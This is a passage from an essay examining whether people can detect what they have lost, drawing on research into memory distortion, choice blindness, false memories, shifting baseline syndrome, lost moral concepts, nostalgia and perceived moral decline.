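Ross suggested in *Relation of Implicit Theories to the Construction of Personal Histories* (1989) that people make these errors because they often work out what they used to think instead of retrieving it. They start from what they think now, then ask themselves whether they are likely to have changed. A woman who favours bussing today, and sees no reason why she would have thought otherwise last month, concludes that she favoured it then. This method is sensible for opinions that rarely change, but it fails when an opinion has changed without the person noticing.

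Wolfe and Williams think another process may contribute. Their students had just read a long text on spanking, so its arguments came to mind easily. Their original opinion may have been a vague feeling they never thought about again. The students might have drawn on whatever came to mind first, without assuming anything about how stable their beliefs were.

On Ross's account, people who expect to have changed should make the opposite mistake and recall too much change. He and Michael Conway had found this in 1984 with students who took a course in study skills. The course did little to improve their skills, but afterwards they remembered having been worse at studying than they had said before it. Students on the waiting list did not show this bias. The students who took the course apparently assumed that it had worked and adjusted their memories to fit.

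Ross did not put his theory as an equation, but a simple one helps to show what follows from it:

recalled past = w × actual past + (1 − w) × (present − assumed change)

Here w is the weight that real memory carries, from 0 to 1. If Wolfe and Williams's students assumed that they had not changed, their averages fit a w of about 0.25. Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman would have rated her life 7 out of 10 before a government came to power and rates it 5 today. If she assumes that nothing has changed, she recalls 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 5, or 5.5, and so remembers a loss of half a point instead of two. If the government has persuaded her that life has improved by two points, she recalls 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 3, or 4, and so remembers an improvement of one point, although her life has got worse by two. The government has caused this error by giving her a false belief about whether her life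 has improved, without altering her memory of any particular event.

A weight of 0.25 is an average that very different groups of people could produce. Everyone might remember a little, or a quarter of people might remember perfectly while the rest report their present view as their past one. In the second case, some people's reports would be reliable, but nobody could identify those people by how sure they sounded.

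Research on life satisfaction suggests that people's present feelings also affect whether they think their lives have got better or worse. In *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022), the economists Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik used surveys from Britain, Germany and France to compare how satisfied people remembered being with how satisfied they had said they were at the time. On the whole, people remembered being less satisfied than they had reported, and so overstated how much their lives had improved. Happy people accounted for this result, while unhappy people tended to exaggerate how much worse their lives had become.

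If a controlling system keeps people content, many of them will sincerely remember having been less content before. Their testimony is weak evidence of progress, because people who had always been equally happy might say the same. Miserable people's testimony is similarly weak evidence of decline, since they would tend to remember a decline even if they had been nearly as miserable ten years ago.

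### A choice forgotten in seconds

People in these studies had weeks or years to forget. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed that people can lose track of a choice almost as soon as they make it.

The experimenter holds up photographs of two women's faces and asks the participant to point to the more attractive one. On some trials, he has hidden a photograph of the other woman behind each one. He lays the photographs face down and slides the one hidden behind the participant's choice across the table, covering the original with his sleeve. The participant picks up a photograph of the woman he rejected, and the experimenter asks him why he chose her.

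The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of faces each and made a swap in three of the pairs. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Including every case in which someone later claimed to have suspected something brings the total to no more than 26%. Participants did somewhat better when they could look for as long as they liked, but whether the two women looked alike made no difference. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*.

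Most participants readily explained a choice they hadn't made. Someone who had picked a blonde but was handed a picture of a brunette might say he liked her dark hair. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Occasionally an explanation fit the original choice instead, as when a participant holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled.

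Researchers have since found choice blindness in other kinds of choices. In *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues let supermarket shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the samples before asking them to taste or smell their favourite again. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (2013), McLaughlin and Somerville extended the method to investments and pensions, where we might expect people to pay more attention.

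Some participants may have noticed the swap but been too polite to accuse a researcher of cheating. This would be a small case of preference falsification, and if it were common, the low detection rates would be weak evidence about memory. Johansson and Hall's group responded to this objection by measuring participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened when participants reported a swap, but after an unreported swap they looked the same as after an ordinary choice. This makes it unlikely that many participants noticed a swap and kept quiet, though a few may have.

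People also do much better with help. In 2013 the French researcher Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues repeated the experiment with an interviewer who first guided participants back through how they had made their choice, moment by moment. The participants then caught most of the swaps. They evidently had the information they needed but did not usually consult it. But a swap in the laboratory happens seconds after the choice, and an interviewer may be able to recover much less about a choice made twenty years ago.

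### Coming to want what one did not choose

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) tested whether people who accept the wrong photograph return to their original preference the next time they see the pair. Forty people chose between pairs of faces and rated them. Three times, the researchers handed each person the photograph they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. Participants then went through all the pairs again without any swaps. They chose the same face again in 93% of cases where there had been no swap, but in only 57% where there had been one. When they hadn't noticed the swap, they repeated their original choice just 44% of the time, so in most of these cases they picked the face they had first rejected.

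Believing that they had chosen a face seems to have made people prefer it. Looking at a face for longer can also make people like it, and a swap gives them longer with the rejected face, so the researchers showed another group the rejected photograph for ten seconds without pretending that anyone had chosen it. This group repeated their original choice 78% of the time, compared with about 62% for people who had gone through a swap in the same experiment.

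In the earlier studies, a changed opinion distorted people's memory of the old one, whereas here a false belief about an old preference changed their current one. The two errors could reinforce each other. If a woman believes someone who tells her that she never cared much for the choir, she may come to care less for it, and her indifference will then seem to confirm what she heard.

People can also mistake altered political opinions for their own. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked 140 people on a Swedish university campus to mark how far they agreed with statements about health care, education and the environment. They answered on a tablet, which then moved two of their marks to the opposite side of the scale. The experimenter went over these two answers and two unaltered ones with them,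 and they could change any that looked wrong. Participants accepted 52% of the altered answers as their own, and only 28% of participants corrected both.

A few minutes later, participants answered the same questions on paper. In 73% of the cases where they had accepted an alteration, they now took the opposite side from their original answer, and in 41% they still did so a week later. For unaltered answers, the figures were 11% and 12%. Participants who had explained why they held the altered opinion shifted further than those who had only read it out. The researchers repeated the study with 232 people and found the same pattern.

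The figure of 41% probably overstates how easily opinions can be changed. People were more likely to accept an alteration when they had been less confident of their original answer, so weak opinions are overrepresented among the accepted cases. It is safer to compare all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones, because the researchers chose at random which to alter. By that comparison, false feedback moved opinions by an average of about 13 points on a 100-point scale within minutes, but only about 5 points after a week.

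Some preference changes caused by false feedback may fade completely. Strandberg and colleagues cite an experiment with faces by Taya and others (2014), in which false feedback changed people's preferences at first but had no effect a week later. Changes in political views may last longer because people can give reasons for those views, and they may remember the reasons after they have forgotten the feedback.

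Later work by the Swedish group found that people can make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), participants who reached the outcome they wanted through an incorrect movement rejected that outcome, often with great confidence, and their later preferences changed too. This supports the idea that people infer what they want partly from what they think they did. Hall and Johansson both worked on the study, so it doesn't count as an independent replication.

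### Remembering what never happened

Choice blindness experiments give people false evidence about a choice, while other experiments give them false evidence about an event. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, researchers falsely told 180 people that they had become ill as children after eating egg salad. A significant minority came to believe it, although they had earlier denied that it had happened. Those who believed it developed a distaste for egg salad and ate fewer egg-salad sandwiches, and the researchers could still detect the effect four months later.

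The best-known method for planting false memories mixes a false event with true ones supplied by relatives. Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell (1995) gave 24 people short accounts of childhood events, including a false one about getting lost in a shopping mall. Over repeated interviews, they encouraged people to remember as much as they could. About a quarter came to remember the false event fully or partly. When Gillian Murphy and colleagues (2023) repeated the study with a much larger group, they counted false memories in about a third.

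These rates depend on what researchers count as a memory. Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin (2024) re-examined data from the larger study and argued that many of the people counted as remembering the suggested event had recalled very little of it. Someone who says "I suppose I must have been frightened" has accepted a story but may not remember anything. Accepting a false story can make a loss nearly as hard to notice as a vivid false memory can. A man who believes that egg salad once made him ill, even if he doesn't remember it, will not feel deprived when the canteen stops serving it.

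The researchers in these studies spoke to people directly or gave them written feedback, whereas more recent experiments have used chatbots and edited images.

### Things people care about more

Few people care much about a face on a card or an egg sandwich, and people seem to be harder to mislead about things they feel strongly about. In Strandberg and colleagues' first experiment, people were most likely to correct an altered answer if their original opinion was both extreme and confident. In the second experiment, politically involved people were no better than others at spotting the alterations, but people who did well on a short test of analytical thinking were better. Strandberg's doctoral dissertation, *The malleability of political attitudes*, came closer to choices with consequences, with studies run around real elections that examined effects on voting intentions. But a voter chooses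 between parties only every few years and may hardly think about them in between.

It would be unethical for researchers to try to make people forget that they had loved a husband or believed in God. It would also be much harder than misleading a participant about which stranger's face she preferred, since that preference rests on a few seconds of looking and nothing else in her life depends on it. A widow has photographs, habits, and friends who knew the couple, and any of these could contradict a false account of her marriage. But the experimenters had only a few minutes and one trick, while a government that runs the schools and newspapers can repeat the same account for thirty years, and the widow's friends may have learned it too.

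The panel studies follow real opinions and lives over longer periods, but few cover a particular thing that people have lost. To test memory of a central loss, researchers would need to record how much people valued something before it disappeared, then ask them ten or twenty years later how much it had meant to them. A survey could do this with members of a choir or speakers of a declining language, if it began before the loss.

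## What can later generations know of what was lost?

The surviving singers of a banned choir can remember it, even if they have forgotten how much they cared about it. Their grandchildren have no memory of it and know only what others have told them. If nobody has mentioned the choir, they may assume that a town of that size never has one.

Much of the research on this problem concerns the natural world, because old catch records and counts sometimes let researchers check what people believe about the past. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued in a one-page essay that scientists in his field tend to treat the fish stocks they found at the start of their careers as normal, and to measure any decline from there. When the next generation starts work there are fewer fish, and the newcomers treat the smaller number as normal. Each generation records a moderate decline, and nobody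 adds the declines together. Pauly named this the shifting baseline syndrome. A *shifting baseline* is a change in what people take as normal because each generation, or each person over time, compares the present with a more recent past.

The scientists Pauly described had evidence about earlier seas, but much of it was anecdotal, and they had no way to use anecdotes in a stock assessment. He mentioned a colleague's grandfather, who fished the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, in the 1920s and was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his mackerel nets. A scientist who began work after the tuna had gone would have had no reason to think they were missing. H. C. Dannevig, an Australian official, reported a similar pattern in 1903, long before Pauly, as Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023) recount in *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*. He found that fishers'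 opinions on whether the supply of Murray cod was the same as before or falling changed gradually and evenly from the youngest to the oldest.

The psychologist Peter Kahn described the same thing in people who have no professional interest in nature. Kahn (2026) argues in *Environmental Generational Amnesia* that people form their idea of a normal environment in childhood, so each generation grows up regarding a more degraded world as normal. He had earlier interviewed children in Houston, many of whom could explain what air pollution was but did not think their own city had it. Houston was among the most polluted cities in the United States, but these children had no experience of cleaner air to compare Houston's with.

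Small shifts in what people consider normal add up quickly. In an invented example, a fish stock falls by 30% in each generation, from 100 to 70 to 49 to 34. If the fourth generation hears nothing from its elders, it takes 34 as normal. If each generation instead settles on a figure halfway between what it finds and what its elders considered normal, the second settles on 85, the third on 67 and the fourth on about 51, so the fourth recognises only a quarter of the total decline. Even if people give their elders' figure nine times the weight of their own, the fourth generation's idea of normal still falls to 86. Telling the young about the past slows the shift, but stops it only if they believe everything they are told and pass it all on.

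Sarah Papworth and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, distinguished two kinds of amnesia. In personal amnesia, people who saw the earlier conditions forget them and come to believe that things were always much as they are now. In generational amnesia, young people never knew the conditions that existed before their time, even if older people still remember them. Later generations could learn a good deal from older people who remember, but little from those who have forgotten. A controlling system would have to change what older people believe about their own lives to make them forget, but it could keep the young from finding out just by separating them from older people, or teaching them that older people exaggerate, until those who remember have died.

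Papworth and colleagues also set conditions for showing that a baseline has shifted. The environment must have changed, and people's perceptions must fit the records of that change. If both conditions hold and perceptions differ by age or experience, generational amnesia may be at work. An old fisherman who says there used to be more fish may be wrong, an error they call a memory illusion. If the records show a change but people of every age think things have stayed the same, the explanation is change blindness. An interviewer without records cannot tell these cases apart.

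### Fishers, garden birds and a German forest

Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish had declined steeply over 60 years. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species as young fishers did, and four times as many depleted fishing sites. Some old fishers had caught 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realised that large species had ever been common near the shore.

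Someone who has fished for forty years would probably have a larger best day's catch than someone who has fished for ten, even if the sea had not changed, because he has had more chances of an exceptional day. But that could hardly account for a twenty-fivefold gap, and it doesn't explain why the young named so few depleted species. Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues also observed that people's idea of what is natural can change so much that they stop believing stories of past abundance. A grandfather can tell his grandson about the grouper, and the grandson may think he is exaggerating.

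Young people may also explain an absence in a way that stops them from looking into it. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* describes fishers at Arraial do Cabo in Brazil, where 73% of the older men who fished with beach seines recognised that one species of shark was overexploited. Beginners were right that the shark existed and that they seldom caught one, but they thought it was naturally rare there.

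Researchers have better records for birds. In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) surveyed 330 people online about ten British species. Participants ranked the birds they recognised by how common they were at the time of the survey and how common they had been when the participant was 18 (Anthropocene Magazine, *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome*, 2020). The researchers compared these rankings with counts, going back to 1962, by volunteers for the British Trust for Ornithology (Jones's thesis, *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, 2021). People of different ages had similar ideas about the present, but older people's rankings of the past agreed significantly better with the counts, even though they had to think back further. Older people were also more likely to think that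 three declining species needed help. A few participants showed personal amnesia.

Jones and colleagues interpret the difference between ages as generational amnesia, but they asked participants only about their own lifetimes. A woman of 25 had to recall the birds of seven years ago, not those of 1970, so her poor answer may show that she has never paid much attention to birds. Ranks can also hide a decline. If all ten species had halved in number, their order would not have changed, and someone who ranked them perfectly for both dates might not know about the decline.

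Two other studies found little or no effect of age or experience. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?* (Jones, Turvey and Papworth, 2021) reports interviews with 44 people who managed or monitored birds in England. More and less experienced people did not differ significantly in how many birds they thought there were, the most they thought there had been, or how many they thought there should be. The researchers calculated that any effect a larger sample might reveal would be too small to matter much in practice. People who work with bird counts may look up past numbers, so beginners would not need to remember them.

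In *Species changes are being misperceived*, Munteanu, Sousa-Silva and colleagues asked 311 people how eighteen kinds of birds and trees in the Black Forest had changed since the respondents turned 18. Only 34% of the judgements matched the records, and age made almost no difference. People noticed declines better than increases. They often failed to notice that blackbirds and nuthatches had both more than doubled since the 1960s, but did better with the capercaillie, a large grouse whose numbers had fallen by 73%. Newspapers had written a great deal about the capercaillie, though, so people may have read about its decline without noticing the bird's absence themselves. Because the survey covered only changes within each person's adult life, it is better evidence about attention and personal memory than about what older people pass on to younger ones.

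Da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026) interviewed people in two rural Brazilian communities about medicinal trees and shrubs, including who had taught them the uses and whom they had taught (*Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*). They expected young people to be less aware of change, especially near the more degraded forest, but perceptions of change were fairly similar across ages. At the better protected site, teaching and learning about the plants also looked more likely to survive the loss of some plants or people. However, long-term residents there said the forest had hardly changed in recent decades. If they were right, there was little change for the young to overlook, so one of Papworth's conditions was not met there.

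Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, gathered 73 studies containing 77 measures of how people perceived environmental conditions. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of the measures and younger people in 9, a split that would very rarely occur by chance. The other 13 were unclear. The size of the gap varied. Among Italian fishers, the youngest generation named over 80% fewer bottom-dwelling species as depleted than the oldest did, while in other places there was almost no difference.

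Most of the 73 studies had no detailed record of past conditions, so they cannot rule out a memory illusion. Soga and Gaston think such an illusion had little influence, because almost all the studies took place where the environment really was deteriorating. They counted only the direction of each result, so a slight difference between ages counted as much as a large one. About four-fifths of the measures came from farmers, fishers and others who live off the land or sea. Fisheries researchers had often set out to find a difference between ages, and may not have published when they found none. None of the studies followed the same people over time. So it is quite well established that older people tend to describe a greater decline, but much less clear whether baselines have shifted as Pauly described, or why.

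If baselines do shift, the process may reinforce itself. *Shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2018) suggests that people who accept a poorer environment will do less to protect it, so their children will grow up with an even poorer one. Something similar could happen to choirs, since people who have never heard one are unlikely to pay for a singing teacher.

Older generations may also pass on a false account of the past. Alleway and colleagues point out that colonists described land as untouched wilderness when Indigenous people had looked after it for thousands of years, and used that description to justify taking it. The colonists' descendants may inherit this baseline and sincerely mourn the loss of a wild forest, without realizing that the people who looked after it were gone before the forest was.

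### Words that have lost their meaning

Fishers who have never seen a big grouper still know what a fish is, and a good photograph would show them most of what they have missed. A photograph would help people less if they had lost the concepts needed to understand it. Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish philosopher, opened *After Virtue* (1981) with a story about such people.

He imagines that the public blames scientists for a series of environmental disasters. Rioters burn laboratories and lynch physicists, and then a political movement takes power, abolishes science teaching, and imprisons or executes the remaining scientists. Much later, people try to revive science, but they have only fragments, such as half-chapters of books, instruments nobody can use, and descriptions of experiments without the theories that gave them a point. They call what they do physics, chemistry and biology, and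 hardly anybody realises that it is not science. Adults argue about relativity and phlogiston, a substance that chemists once wrongly thought burning things gave off, and children learn parts of the periodic table by heart. Because people have lost most of the beliefs that once connected these ideas, they cannot settle their arguments, and choosing between theories comes to look like a matter of taste.

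MacIntyre claims that the philosophy of his own day would not help them. An analytic philosopher might describe perfectly how people used the word "neutrino" and still miss the disorder, because it would be in the usage itself. A phenomenologist, who studies experience from the inside, would find nothing missing either, because believing something feels much the same whether or not the belief makes sense.

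He then suggests that our moral language really is in this condition. He argues that people once understood moral rules as instructions for moving from what they were to what they could become if they fulfilled their natural purpose, an idea he traces to Aristotle. When Enlightenment thinkers gave up the idea of a natural purpose, they kept many of the rules and tried to justify them in other ways, and MacIntyre thinks all their attempts failed. He thinks academic historians would not detect the breakdown, because they try not to judge the past by any moral standard. They would record one set of moral beliefs and then another, but could not say that the later set was fragmentary.

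MacIntyre's main evidence is that modern moral disputes never end. In arguments about war, abortion or private medicine, each side may reason correctly from its own premises, but neither can give the other a reason to accept them. He compares this with the taboos that Captain Cook's sailors met in Polynesia. Islanders told them that men and women must not eat together because it was taboo, but could say little more about what that meant. MacIntyre adopts anthropologists' suggestion that the rules had once belonged to a set of beliefs that made sense of them, and that people had lost the beliefs but kept the rules. He points to how easily King Kamehameha II abolished the taboos in Hawaii in 1819. But the king's cousin Kekuaokalani raised an army to defend the old religion and died in battle, so at least some people evidently still thought the taboos mattered.

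A rule that nobody can explain is a reasonable clue that something has been lost, but people may also have followed it for bad reasons from the start. Endless disagreement is a weak clue, because people may disagree when moral questions are hard or when more of them take part in the argument. There would have been more disagreement about slavery in Aristotle's Athens, for example, if slaves had been able to vote. In *Ethics after Babel* (1988), Jeffrey Stout objected that MacIntyre also overlooks how much people still agree on. Almost everyone agrees that torturing children is wrong, which is partly why people argue about questions like abortion instead.

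MacIntyre expected his suggestion to sound implausible at first because, if it were true, almost nobody would have noticed the catastrophe it describes. This is a reason not to dismiss it too quickly. But a false story about an unnoticed catastrophe would also sound implausible, so the implausibility doesn't help us decide whether his suggestion is true.

### After the buffalo

MacIntyre wrote centuries after the loss he describes, but Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow people of Montana, lived through his own. In the 1880s, when he was in his thirties, the buffalo disappeared and the Crow settled on a reservation. As an old man he told his life story to Frank Linderman, a white writer and former trapper who published it in 1930. Plenty Coups would not continue the story past the disappearance of the buffalo. He said that his people's hearts fell to the ground and they could not lift them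 up again, and that "after this nothing happened".

A good deal did happen. Plenty Coups farmed, went to Washington to defend Crow land and encouraged young people to go to school. The obvious explanation is that he was describing grief. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear considers whether he might have meant something closer to the literal truth. Lear asks what would have to be the case for the remark to be true, without claiming to know what was in Plenty Coups's mind.

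Lear's answer begins with the coup-stick. A Crow warrior could plant it in the ground during a battle to mark a place from which he would not retreat, or win honour by striking an armed enemy with it before harming him. These acts depended on an enemy who understood them and on a way of life in which fighting and hunting mattered most. Once the American government had stopped war between the tribes, a young man could still push a painted stick into the ground, but he could not count coup by doing so, just as nobody can be promoted in an army that no longer exists. Lear thinks the change went further. The Crow had understood even cooking a meal partly as preparation for a hunt or a fight. They went on cooking, but meals no longer had that purpose. In this sense nothing happened, because nothing could still count as the kind of event that had made up a Crow life.

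Other Crow said similar things. Pretty Shield, a medicine woman, told Linderman that she was trying to live a life she did not understand. Two Leggings, a warrior, ended his life story by saying that nothing happened afterwards and that they just lived. This makes it less likely that Plenty Coups was only describing his private sadness. Plenty Coups and Two Leggings may also have stopped where they did because Crow men expected a life story to consist of war and horse-stealing, and they had no more of either to tell.

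Whichever explanation is right, Plenty Coups had noticed a loss. Right after saying that nothing happened, he reminded Linderman, who had been there, that he had seen what happened to the Crow when the buffalo went away. Like Mond in *Brave New World*, he seems to contradict himself, but he is using two standards. He had nothing to report by the old standard, though by a more general one the Crow had suffered a disaster that any neighbour could see.

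His grandchildren's position was different. A Crow child born in 1900 could learn from the old what counting coup was, and could define it correctly for a visitor. She would then know roughly what her people had lost. But she could not aim to count coup, or be ashamed of having failed to, and without that she might understand it about as well as a modern reader understands a duel. A generation can recover some of what it loses in this way from neighbours or old books. In 1941 the Crow brought back the Sun Dance, which they had given up in the 1870s, by learning it from the Shoshone, but the wars in which their grandparents had hoped the dance would help them were over.

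### Having no word for it

The philosopher Miranda Fricker has written about people who lack a concept that nobody around them has yet. *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) recounts the case of Carmita Wood, who worked in a department of nuclear physics at Cornell University. A professor repeatedly touched her, and once cornered her in a lift and kissed her. She began using the stairs to avoid him, developed back and neck pain, asked for a transfer and, when none came, resigned. When she applied for unemployment benefit and had to say why she had left, she wrote that it was for personal reasons, and the officials turned her down.

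In 1975 Wood talked to a group of women at the university, who found that all of them had experienced something similar. They wanted to hold a public meeting about it but did not know what to call it on the posters. They tried "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion" before somebody suggested "harassment". Fricker calls Wood's earlier position *hermeneutical injustice*. Society lacked a shared concept that Wood needed, because women had played too small a part in law, politics, journalism and the other work that produces such concepts. This gap could arise without anyone removing the phrase from use, since the men who dominated those professions had little need for it.

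Wood knew that she hated what the professor did, and she changed her route through the building to avoid him. The philosopher Rebecca Mason argues in *Two Kinds of Unknowing* (2011) that women like Wood may have understood their experience well enough, while the people with power over them did not. If Mason is right, the women needed a name mainly so that officials would listen. Whether or not she is right, having no shared word made it harder for Wood to discover that the same thing was happening to other women. Like the shipyard worker who blamed his age for his breathlessness, Wood minded what was happening to her but could not describe it as an injury that others shared.

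Societies can lose concepts as well as gain them. If people stopped using the phrase "sexual harassment", and the laws and training that go with it disappeared, a woman in Wood's position fifty years later might again write "personal reasons" for leaving her job. She would probably still take the stairs to avoid the man. A missing word is more dangerous when the loss causes no distress. Someone who has never heard of a free press can read the only newspaper without any symptom like Wood's neck pain to signal that something is wrong.

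### Could a loss be undetectable?

MacIntyre claims only that the usual disciplines would miss a loss of concepts, though his opening story seems to imply that the people who lost them could never find out. He says that he has found out himself, and he proposes to detect the loss with a kind of history that judges whether a practice is in good order or has fallen apart. But he could write such a history only because people had gone on copying Aristotle. Without those texts, he might still have found modern moral arguments unsatisfying, but he could hardly have said what was missing.

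Plenty Coups had been a warrior himself, so he did not need old books to know what was lost, though his words might not have survived him without Linderman. Carmita Wood had no better past to remember and no text to consult, but she had her own distress and, eventually, other people to compare it with. A different source of evidence survived the loss in each case, which suggests that concealing a loss completely is harder than it looks in MacIntyre's story, particularly in the first generation.

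The three cases don't show how often such losses happen. Anyone who gives an example of a lost concept must already have detected the loss, so a list of examples will contain only detected losses, however many undetected ones there are. For the same reason, nobody can prove by example that a completely undetectable loss has ever occurred.

People can sometimes know that something is missing without knowing what it was. Sophocles wrote more than a hundred plays. Seven survive complete, and classicists know the titles of many of the others. When the last speaker of an unwritten language dies, we can be sure that its speakers had jokes nobody will hear again. Such knowledge may lead people to record the next language before it disappears, but it isn't enough to judge whether a particular lost play was worth reading.

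A loss would be completely undetectable only if it left no witnesses, no records, no outsiders who still had the thing, and nobody unhappy in a way that might lead them to wonder. A controlling system could perhaps achieve this for a minor custom in one valley over a century, but it would have to be extraordinarily thorough to do the same for something as large as a religion or a literature. In Huxley's *Brave New World*, the World State has had six hundred years and complete control over how people grow up, yet one of its Controllers has read *Othello* and women on a reservation still have children.

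## Is nostalgia evidence that something was lost?

Plenty Coups longed for the life his people had led with the buffalo, and the buffalo really had gone. Other people long for the past when little has changed except their age. If an old man misses the village dances of his youth, a visitor can't tell from that alone whether the village stopped holding dances or he stopped going.

Nostalgia still looks promising as evidence of loss, though people can feel nostalgic for several reasons, only some of which involve a loss. It looks promising because a person who misses something usually has some memory of it and some liking for it. If a controlling system had completely changed her memories and tastes, she would have nothing to miss.

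### What a nostalgic person believes

The physician Johannes Hofer introduced the word "nostalgia" in 1688 as a diagnosis for crippling homesickness (De Brigard, 2018, *Nostalgia and Mental Simulation*). Doctors found it mostly in Swiss soldiers, and some doctors attributed it to eardrum damage from years of clanging cowbells.

Later writers mostly assumed that a nostalgic person thinks the past was better than the present, but Howard (2012) argues in *Nostalgia* that she need not. His main example is the kind of memory Proust described, in which a cake dipped in tea brings back a whole forgotten scene. Such memories arrive by chance, usually because of something in the person's surroundings, and vanish within seconds. They can also be of bad times. A woman might smell floor polish and feel a pang for the boarding school where she was miserable, even though she knows she is happier now. On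 Howard's account, she only has to see the remembered past, for that moment, as desirable and beyond recovery. Sweeney has since replied that she need not even see it as beyond recovery. If both are right, a person can feel a pang of nostalgia without believing that things used to be better or that they have gone for good.

Howard leaves aside people who long for an era they never lived in, but De Brigard thinks they are nostalgic in the ordinary sense. He points to research suggesting that remembering uses much of the same brain network as imagining the future or how the past might have gone differently. He concludes that nostalgia involves a mental simulation, which may or may not be a memory. The hero of Woody Allen's film *Midnight in Paris*, who pines for the 1920s, has built his simulation from something other than memories of that time. Sedikides and Wildschut, in *On the Nature of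 Nostalgia*, take the narrower view that nostalgia is fundamentally about experiences a person remembers having.

They may partly be disagreeing about what a word means. A man who longs for the 1920s can tell from his date of birth whether he lived through them. Someone who did live through a period will find it harder to notice how much of his picture of it comes from films he has seen since.

People can also be wrong about what would satisfy their longing. De Brigard cites Juvenal Urbino, a young doctor in García Márquez's *Love in the Time of Cholera*, who pines in Paris for his Caribbean home and is disappointed when he sees it again. De Brigard favours an older suggestion that nostalgic people want some feature of the past in their present lives. A man who keeps thinking about his childhood with his mother may need better company now. His nostalgia would then be better evidence of what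 he lacks today than of what his childhood was like. In a survey De Brigard describes, adults were more nostalgic for "not having to worry" than for home. Most of them had probably lost that freedom by growing up, not because an institution took it from them.

In *The Future of Nostalgia* (2001), Svetlana Boym, a literary scholar who had emigrated from Leningrad, distinguished two attitudes to a vanished past. People with restorative nostalgia want to rebuild the lost home, and think of themselves as defending truth or tradition. People with reflective nostalgia dwell on the absence and don't expect to end it. For example, one former member of a banned choir might campaign to refound it exactly as it was, while another keeps a hymnbook and tells funny stories about the conductor. The second is probably the better witness, since he can admit the choir's faults without harming a campaign, but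 the first is more likely to look for records such as the old membership lists.

### Longing and loneliness

Psychologists began to study the causes and effects of nostalgia in earnest with seven studies published in 2006. In *Nostalgia*, Wildschut, Sedikides and colleagues first analysed 42 stories that readers had sent to a magazine of the same name, then asked 172 British students to write about an event that made them nostalgic. People mostly wrote about themselves with friends or family, or at occasions such as weddings. Two-thirds of the magazine stories moved from something bad to something good, and 29% moved from good to bad.

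When the researchers looked at what triggers nostalgia, people said they felt it when things were going badly or when they were lonely. In one experiment, participants who read a sad story were more likely to feel nostalgic immediately afterwards than those who read a neutral one. De Brigard lists later experiments in which boredom, a sense of meaninglessness and cold temperatures had the same effect. Nostalgia seems to help with some of these troubles. Wildschut and colleagues found that it strengthened people's sense of their social bonds, raised their opinion of themselves and improved their mood.

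These experiments weaken nostalgia as evidence of loss. The researchers decided who read the sad story, so the two groups should have had much the same pasts, and what they had lost could not explain why one group felt more nostalgic. Similarly, a hard winter could make a whole town nostalgic even if nothing else there had changed.

Loneliness can also result from a loss. When the elders of a religious settlement forbid letters to relatives who have left, a member may grow lonely and start thinking about summers with her brother. The ban has deprived her of her brother's company, which made her lonely, and the loneliness made her nostalgic. An investigator could ask when the members began to feel this way, and whether people in a similar settlement without a ban feel it too. But if the settlement kept its members busy and cheerful, they might seldom feel nostalgic, so the absence of nostalgia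 would not show that they had lost nothing.

### The illusion of moral decline

The best evidence that people report losses that didn't happen comes from surveys about other people's morals. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) collected 177 survey questions about whether people's morals were changing, which 220,772 Americans answered between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most people said that morality had declined, and they were about as likely to say so in one decade as in another. The paper also collected 58 questions put to 354,120 people in 59 other countries between 1996 and 2007, and most people reported a decline on 86% of those.

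They then looked for survey questions about the present. If people had been getting steadily worse, answers to "Were you treated with respect all day yesterday?" should have got worse too. Researchers had asked 107 such questions at least twice, at least ten years apart, and some 4.5 million Americans had answered between 1965 and 2020. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in answers. The result was similar for more than seven million answers from other countries. Mastroianni and Gilbert also cite a review of experiments in which two players each choose to cooperate or to cheat the other. Cooperation in these games rose between 1956 and 2017, although most people believe it fell.

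"The Illusion of Moral Decline" suggests that two ordinary biases together make people think morality is declining. People pay more attention to bad behaviour than to good, and the news reports plenty of it, so strangers seem wicked today. Bad memories also fade faster than good ones or become less upsetting, so strangers seem to have been nicer in the past. If this is right, people should see less decline among those they know, about whom they hear more good things. They should also see little decline before their own birth, because they have no memories of that time.

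Both predictions held. People thought that acquaintances they had known since 2005 had become slightly kinder and more honest by 2020, but that people in general had become less so. To test the other prediction, the researchers asked 387 Americans how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people had been at five points in time, on a scale from 1 to 7. Transparent Replications' *Report #10* (2024) repeated this study with 533 people. The table gives the average change in rating from each point to the next.

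| Period | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| From 40 to 20 years before the person's birth | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| From 20 years before birth to birth | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| From birth to age 20 | −0.18 | −0.31 |
| From age 20 to the time of the study | −0.68 | −0.73 |

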